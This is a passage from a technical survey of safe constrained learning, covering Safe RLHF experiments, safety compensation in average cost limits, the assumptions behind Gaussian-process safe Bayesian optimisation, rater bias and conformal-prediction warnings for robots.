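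### Two experiments with SafeX-RLHF

Chen and colleagues compared ZO-LBPG with a primal-dual method, which adjusts a multiplier and guarantees feasibility only on average over the run. Their first test was an artificial problem with six states, three actions, three constraints and 18 parameters. The best feasible policy earned 5.31 and the starting policy 3.87. They ran 2,000 updates with ten random seeds, with simulated evaluators:

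| Evaluators per query | Method | Infeasible updates | Lowest margin of any policy run | Final reward below the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | ZO-LBPG | 0% | +0.052 | 0.58 |
| 64 | Primal-dual | 66.6% | −0.192 | 0.08 |
| 8 | ZO-LBPG | 0% | +0.048 | 0.93 |
| 8 | Primal-dual | 68.9% | −0.242 | 0.18 |

The runs with eight evaluators also used a quarter as many responses. ZO-LBPG achieved about 60% of the possible improvement in reward with the more precise feedback and 35% with the noisier feedback. Doubling the number of pairs narrowed the gap from 0.58 to 0.48, so part of the loss comes from imprecise slope estimates, and more queries can recover it. The primal-dual method's gap is small partly because the method breaks the limit, and an infeasible policy can earn more than a feasible one.

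The second test used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion parameters, and prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. The researchers froze the model except for eight added parameters. The reward and cost models from Safe RLHF simulated 256 evaluators per query, and each method ran for 300 updates with three seeds:

| Method | Updates with a negative estimated margin | Lowest estimated margin | Helpfulness at the end |
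|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | 0% | +0.025 | 2.74 |
| Primal-dual | 43.5% | −0.51 | 2.94 (2.86 over feasible updates) |
| No constraint (one seed) | 91.7% | −1.03 | 3.52 |

Helpfulness began at 2.39, so ZO-LBPG made about three quarters of the gain that the primal-dual method made with its feasible policies. That seems a modest sacrifice for staying within the limit. The evidence that it stayed within the limit is a little weaker than it looks in the table, because the estimated margins have a standard error of about 0.05, twice the lowest margin. Chen and colleagues also state that none of the altered policies used in step 2 was infeasible, but they measured the average margin of all the altered policies in each update, which was never clearly negative but doesn't show that each policy was feasible.

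In both tests, they also calculated the allowances for error from the data and set the smoothness constants from measurements, so the runs don't satisfy the exact conditions of the theorem. All the answers were simulated. Each language-model run used about 157 million of them, which would take people some 437,000 hours at ten seconds each.

### A safe average with harmful answers

Every limit in this section applies to an average, so harmless answers can offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation". This is a worse problem than with a money budget, because a learned cost doesn't measure harm. In Safe RLHF, the cost comes from a logistic model of people's labels, so a cost of 4 means about 98% of people would call the answer unsafe, and a cost of −4 means about 98% would call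 it safe.

Suppose a model gives answers with a cost of 4 to 45% of prompts and answers with a cost of −4 to the rest. Its average cost is −0.4, which meets a limit of zero. With 4,000 reserved prompts and δ = 0.1, the high-confidence test would give an upper bound of about −0.32, so the model would pass. SafeX-RLHF also allows this in every policy it runs. In its language-model test, the margin of a single answer lies between −2.25 and 2.75, so a policy could give the worst possible answer to 55% of prompts and still be feasible.

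The objection is therefore right about the definition, but it doesn't show that trained models behave this way. A designer can respond in several ways.

The simplest fix is to change what the average measures. If a harmful answer counts as 1 and any other answer as 0, the average is the share of harmful answers, and very safe answers can't offset harmful ones. The model above would score 45%. To be 95% confident that the share is below 0.1%, people would have to check about 3,000 answers and find no harmful ones. This measure treats an insult and instructions for a weapon alike, so a designer may want separate limits for different kinds of harm.

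Another way is to constrain the whole distribution of costs. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) requires that, at every level of cost, the policy's share of answers above that level be no larger than a reference policy's. Safe answers then can't make up for extra harmful ones. In its experiments, versions that gave more weight to the worst answers beat Safe RLHF more often than they lost when judged for harmlessness on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. But the protection depends on the reference policy. If that policy gives a dangerous answer to one in a hundred prompts, the new policy may do so too.

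A designer can also check each answer before the user sees it. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues propose sampling several answers from an unchanged model and picking the one with the highest r − λc, but a high enough reward can still outweigh a cost. With λ = 2, an answer with reward 10 and cost 3 scores 4 and beats a harmless answer with reward 3 and cost 0. A filter that blocks every answer with a cost above zero would reject the first answer.

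Such a filter comes closest to the strict rule that Du and colleagues set aside, but it depends on the cost model being right about each answer. SABRE's certainty about every action also depended on error-free labels. If 5% of a model's answers are harmful and the filter misses one in ten of them, about 0.5% of the answers that reach users are harmful.

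## What the guarantee assumes

The claim that a returned arm is feasible depends on five premises:

1. The true constraint belongs to the class of functions that the learner fits.
2. The learner has a correct bound on the constraint's size or smoothness.
3. The noise in the answers behaves as the learner assumes.
4. The answers measure the constraint that the designer cares about.
5. People will use the arm under the same conditions in which the learner made its queries.

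If all five premises hold, the arm is feasible in use with probability at least 1 − δ. But δ does not include the chance that a premise is false. If δ is 5% and there is a 10% chance that some premise fails, the probability that the arm is infeasible could be as high as 14.5%.

### A straight line through a curved constraint

Suppose a drug's toxicity is 0.1 times the square of the dose, and the limit is 0.8. Doses 1, 2 and 3 then have toxicities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, so dose 3 is unsafe. The learner wrongly assumes that toxicity follows a straight line, a + b × dose. It cannot try dose 3 until it has certified that dose as safe, so it queries doses 1 and 2 n times each. Each measurement has normal noise with standard deviation 0.1.

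The line through the two average answers gives dose 3 a toxicity of twice the average at dose 2 minus the average at dose 1. That comes to 2 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.7, which is below the limit. The variance of this estimate is 0.05/n. With the interval formula for fixed queries, three arms and δ = 0.05, the results are:

| Queries of each dose | Typical interval for dose 3 | Chance of certifying dose 3 as safe |
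|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 to 0.92 | 5% |
| 50 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 53% |
| 100 | 0.63 to 0.77 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.68 to 0.72 | almost 100% |

The interval shrinks around the wrong number, so the learner becomes more certain of a false conclusion as it collects more data.

The error comes from extrapolating a curve that bends upward. ACOL, which may query any arm, would split its first round between doses 1 and 3. Its estimate for dose 3 would be right on average, but its estimate for dose 2 would be too high (0.5 instead of 0.4). If the curve bent downward, the same design would underestimate the toxicity of dose 2. Testing the chosen arm separately before release, as with tuned intervals, avoids the problem because averaging the answers for one arm doesn't require a model. In safe exploration, however, that test would already expose someone to dose 3.

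### Testing the model

A lack-of-fit test compares the average answer at each arm with the model's prediction for that arm. If the difference is too large to be noise, the model is wrong. In the example, the line has two weights, so it passes exactly through the averages at both doses and there is no difference to test.

Adding dose 1.5 lets the learner test whether toxicity is linear. The true toxicity there is 0.225, and the line between doses 1 and 2 gives 0.25. The learner needs about 190 queries of each of the three doses to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. About 100 of each are usually enough to certify dose 3, so the learner would probably have certified it by then. Even a very precise test covers only the doses that the learner has tried, so it would miss the problem if toxicity were linear up to dose 2 and then jumped.

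Xie and colleagues' method for teaching a robot through directional corrections either learns the constraint within a known number of corrections or reports that no constraint in its hypothesis space fits. In the pendulum task, for example, the limit is 16 corrections. If the person is still correcting the robot after that, at least one assumption behind the limit is false. The cause might be a missing feature or a single wrong correction. If the person stops too early, the method can't detect either problem.

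Another way to address the straight-line problem is to use a more flexible model, such as a Gaussian process, which can fit many kinds of curve. Its intervals depend on a kernel, a function that specifies how similar the values at two inputs tend to be. A common kernel has a length scale, roughly the distance over which the function can change substantially. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) shows that for this kernel the intervals remain valid if the assumed length scale is too short, but can fail if it is too long.

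They tested this with 50 random functions and 10,000 datasets for each, assuming a length scale of 0.5 when the true one was 0.2. With δ = 0.01, the intervals missed part of the function in more than 1% of the datasets for six of the 50 functions. When they generated test functions in the standard way, as sums of randomly placed bumps, they found no such failures. The choice of test functions can therefore make a method look safe in simulation.

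Fiedler and colleagues also derive intervals that allow for a wrong kernel, given a bound on how far the assumed kernel can be from the true one. These intervals contained every function in every repetition, but their average width was about 95. If the test functions had the same norm as the one plotted in the paper, their values could only lie between −2 and 2, so the intervals would have added no information.

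### A norm that nobody knows

SafeOpt and its relatives use intervals of the form

estimate ± β × (standard deviation), where β = B + a term for the noise.

B is an upper bound on the function's norm, a measure of its complexity. Suppose the function is a sum of bumps shaped like the kernel k, with heights α₁, α₂, … and centres x₁, x₂, …. Its squared norm is the sum of αᵢαⱼ·k(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs. If k(x, x) = 1, one bump of height 2 has norm 2, and the sum of two such bumps far apart has norm about 2.8. An engineer may know how quickly discomfort can rise with frequency, but can seldom know B for a function that nobody has seen.

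In 2021, Fiedler and colleagues conceded that the norm could be hard to bound, but hoped that knowledge of the application would help. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, a 2024 paper from the same group, is more critical. It reviews the known formulas for the norm and finds no way to derive a numerical bound from realistic knowledge in non-trivial cases. According to the paper, every known implementation had instead set β by rule of thumb, often to a constant such as 2, 3 or 4, which voids the safety guarantee. (The tuned intervals in the ACOL experiments have the same weakness.)

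In defence of these constants, researchers have used them successfully on real robots. But a constant that works for most functions can be dangerous for a few. The 2024 paper tested 100 random functions with a true norm of 10, running each method 10,000 times on each function:

| Method | Runs that never got started | Runs with an unsafe query, average | Runs with an unsafe query, worst function | Final performance |
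|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

With B = 2.5, the average failure rate was below the permitted 1%, but the guarantee is meant to hold for every function, and the worst function's failure rate was more than 13 times the permitted rate. A generous guess of B = 20 made the intervals so wide that two thirds of the runs could not expand beyond the seed set.

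### Safety from a slope limit

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, is the alternative that the 2024 paper proposes. It certifies a new arm x′ from a single answer y about arm x if

y + E + L·|x − x′| ≤ τ,

where L is again the largest possible slope and E is the largest possible error in an answer. This is SafeOpt's rule for enlarging the safe set, with y + E in place of the upper end of the cost interval. In the nerve stimulator example, the limit was 0.6 and L was 0.2. If an answer at frequency 1 is 0.12 and E is 0.05, the clinic can certify frequencies up to 3.15.

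If L and E are correct, every query is safe with certainty. LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to choose among the certified arms, but a poor choice of kernel or β can only make the search less efficient. The drawback is that there is no proof that LoSBO explores the whole reachable region, and according to the 2024 paper, there are probably cases in which it doesn't.

L is usually unknown too, and estimating it from data would require queries already known to be safe. In the experiments above, the researchers calculated L from the true function and added 10%, so the zero failure rate was measured with the assumption satisfied. Still, a slope limit is easier than a norm to discuss with a doctor or engineer. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, recommend LoSBO for tuning controllers, and *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization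 for Automotive Control* (2025) claims the first application of the approach to a real-world safety-critical problem.

The error bound E is also a strong requirement. Normally distributed noise can be arbitrarily large, so no E is certain to cover it. Yes-or-no answers are worse, because one taster's "no complaint" doesn't rule out a recipe that almost everyone else dislikes. E would have to be close to 1, and LoSBO could never certify a second recipe at a limit of 5%.

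### When the noise has heavy tails

Most of the confidence intervals so far assume sub-Gaussian noise with a known scale. Some sensors produce extreme errors much more often than sub-Gaussian noise would, and the size of the errors may depend on the setting being tested. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) instead requires that the learner can simulate the noise.

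At each step, the algorithm draws a number of simulated errors and takes the largest absolute value as its bound on the real error. For a single function, m draws are enough if (1 − ν)ᵐ ≤ κ, where ν is the permitted chance that the real error exceeds the bound, and κ is the permitted chance that the draws give a bound too small to meet that limit. The algorithm lowers κ over time so that its values across all steps add up to a fixed total. With the paper's settings, ν = 0.1 and a total κ of 0.001, it needs 71 draws at the first step and 171 at the 200th.

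The safety theorem gives a 1 − ν probability of safety for the whole run, but the proof bounds the noise only one step at a time. Twenty independent risks of 10% would give an 88% chance that at least one occurs. The real risk should be much lower, because the interval uses the combined size of all the error bounds, and the errors are rarely all close to their bounds. The method also still requires knowing the function's norm.

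In a test with heavy-tailed noise, the standard method made unsafe queries and the new one did not. However, Tokmak and colleagues gave the standard method a noise scale of 0.00001, when the typical error in the middle of the range was about 0.1. The standard method might have failed just as badly with normally distributed noise of that size. They also tuned a simulated robot arm for 200 steps without an unsafe query, using normally distributed noise.

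### Simulating the function itself

Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, extend the idea from noise to the unknown function, which removes the need for a norm. The designer chooses a set of basic shapes and a probability distribution for their weights. The algorithm then takes these steps:

1. Draw many random functions from this distribution.
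2. Subtract simulated noise from the real answers, and change the weights of each function as little as possible so that it passes through the results.
3. At every arm, use the lowest and highest values among these functions as the interval.
4. Query only arms whose interval lies on the safe side of the threshold.

This works even for functions with jumps, which a slope limit would exclude. In an example with 1,000 arms, the standard theory required 21,338 random functions. Only 41 of them determined the interval at one or more arms. A refined method that takes this into account needed 674 functions.

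The proof assumes that the true function is one more independent draw from the same distribution as the simulated ones. If the designer's distribution contains only gently varying functions and the real constraint changes abruptly, the intervals may miss the change. The safety probability is also an average over functions of the assumed kind, so it could be much lower for a particular function. Tokmak and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong distribution to future work.

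Tuning a real pendulum for 20 steps produced no unsafe trials. The guarantee covers each step separately and permits a 10% risk, so even a method with exactly that risk would have a 12% chance of the same result if the steps were independent. The result is encouraging, but it can't confirm that the risk stays within the 10% limit.

### What people's answers measure

Correct intervals for people's answers do not help if the answers measure the wrong thing. The adverse events counted in the arthritis trial included illnesses the drug did not cause. People may also mean different things by "safe". Xie and colleagues describe a restaurant where some diners are comfortable with a delivery robot a foot or two away, while others want it to stay farther away.

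One way to separate these problems is to write a rating as

y = (true cost) + b + u + η.

Here b is a bias that all raters share, u is one rater's personal deviation with variance s², and η is fresh noise with variance σ². If J raters give n ratings each, the average has variance

s²/J + σ²/(Jn)

and an expected error of b. Asking the same people more often reduces only the second term, and asking more people reduces both. Neither affects b.

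Suppose an arm's cost is 0.05 above the limit, but all raters underestimate the cost by 0.1, perhaps because they watch videos in which a hazard is hard to see. Let s be 0.2 and σ be 0.5. If the learner certifies the arm when a one-sided 95% bound is below the limit, these invented figures give:

| Raters | Ratings from each | Standard error | Chance of certifying the unsafe arm |
|---|---|---|---|
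| 10 | 10 | 0.081 | 15% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.063 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.008 | almost 100% |

A large and varied panel is the right way to handle disagreement among raters, but if the raters share a bias, it makes a wrong answer seem precise. Detecting the bias requires an outside measurement of at least some arms, such as a laboratory test or a distance sensor. The designer can then subtract the average difference between ratings and measurements from the ratings of the other arms, but this works only if the bias is the same for those arms as for the measured ones.

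Two diners may disagree because they want the robot to keep different distances, rather than because one made an error. The robot could then learn a separate limit for each, which is feasible when a limit takes only a few dozen corrections. Xie and colleagues also let a user's standard vary from moment to moment within a fixed set of acceptable constraints. A lasting change is harder to handle. If people tolerate more as they get used to a robot, combining old and new labels gives a limit somewhere between their old and new standards. Repeating some early questions later would reveal the change.

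### From the test to everyday use

Conformal prediction needs no model of the constraint or the noise. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) uses it to build a warning system for robots. A person watches a robot's runs and stops each one when it becomes unsafe. The system records the state at that moment, such as the robot's position and speed, and later raises an alarm whenever the robot comes within a distance r of a recorded state.

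To choose r, the method uses the distance from each error state to its nearest neighbour among the others. Suppose there are 19 recorded errors and one future error. If the 20 states are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the future error's distance is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 18 smallest, so r can be set for a permitted miss rate of 10%. With N recorded errors, the permitted miss rate can't be below 1/(N + 1) unless the alarm sounds everywhere, so 19 errors can't support a rate below 5%.

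The system is guaranteed to miss at most a chosen share of unsafe runs, on average over possible sets of recordings. If 20% of runs become unsafe and the chosen share is 10%, at most 2% of all runs are unsafe without an alarm. The guarantee does not limit false alarms. An alarm may come only when the person would have stopped the robot, so Feldman and colleagues suggest stopping runs early or marking a state several steps before the failure. They assume that the person is right about when to stop the robot.

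Exchangeability holds if the recorded and future errors are independent draws from the same distribution. It can fail if the recordings come from daylight flights and the robot later flies at night, or if engineers use the warnings to improve the robot. Feldman and colleagues switch a quadcopter to a backup controller when its plan enters the suspected region, and report improved safety in tests with 30 flights across six tasks. But the new controller may make different errors from the old one, so the original miss rate may no longer apply. A bandit learner that chooses each query based on earlier answers breaks exchangeability in a similar way.

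### Becoming more cautious after an error

Some methods correct themselves during use. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, consider a trial in which a new treatment is allowed to be at most ω worse than standard care. Nobody can observe how a patient on the new treatment would have done on the standard one. The method therefore trains a predictor on some earlier patients, measures its errors on others and adds a margin to the prediction, so that the true outcome under standard care is below the resulting estimate with probability 1 − ε. The new treatment violates the constraint if its outcome is more than ω below this estimate.

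The learner then adjusts how wide its safety intervals are. It keeps a running score Δ, which changes after each patient by

η × (1 if there was a violation, otherwise 0, minus the permitted rate per step).

The width multiplier β is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability (1 + Δ)/2. With η = 0.2 and a permitted rate of 5%, a violation raises Δ by 0.19 and a safe result lowers it by 0.01:

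| Event | Δ afterwards | β afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| First violation | 0.69 | 1.02 |
| Second violation | 0.88 | 1.55 |
| 19 safe results | 0.69 | 1.02 |

If Δ reaches 1, β becomes infinite and the learner may use only treatments known to be safe at the start. This limits the total number of violations even if the Gaussian process is wrong. In a trial of 200 patients with these settings, the limit is 6.7%, or 13 patients, before any allowance for errors in the estimate of standard care. This guarantee is much weaker than one that every query is safe, and the learner becomes more cautious only after a patient has had a bad outcome.

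Avery and colleagues also adjust for differences between earlier and current patients. If people over 70 make up 20% of patients at the first hospital and 40% at the second, the method counts each older patient's data twice and each younger patient's 0.75 times. This restores exchangeability if age is the only relevant difference, but it can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. When the patient population changes gradually, the method gives older data less weight and uses standard care at every other step to keep its data current. Using standard care this often halves the rate at which the method can try new treatments.

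In experiments with a chemical reaction simulator and film ratings, violations stayed within the chosen rate. But the correction depends on detecting violations. If patients don't report a side effect, the score falls after each apparently safe result, and the learner narrows its safety margin while the harm continues.
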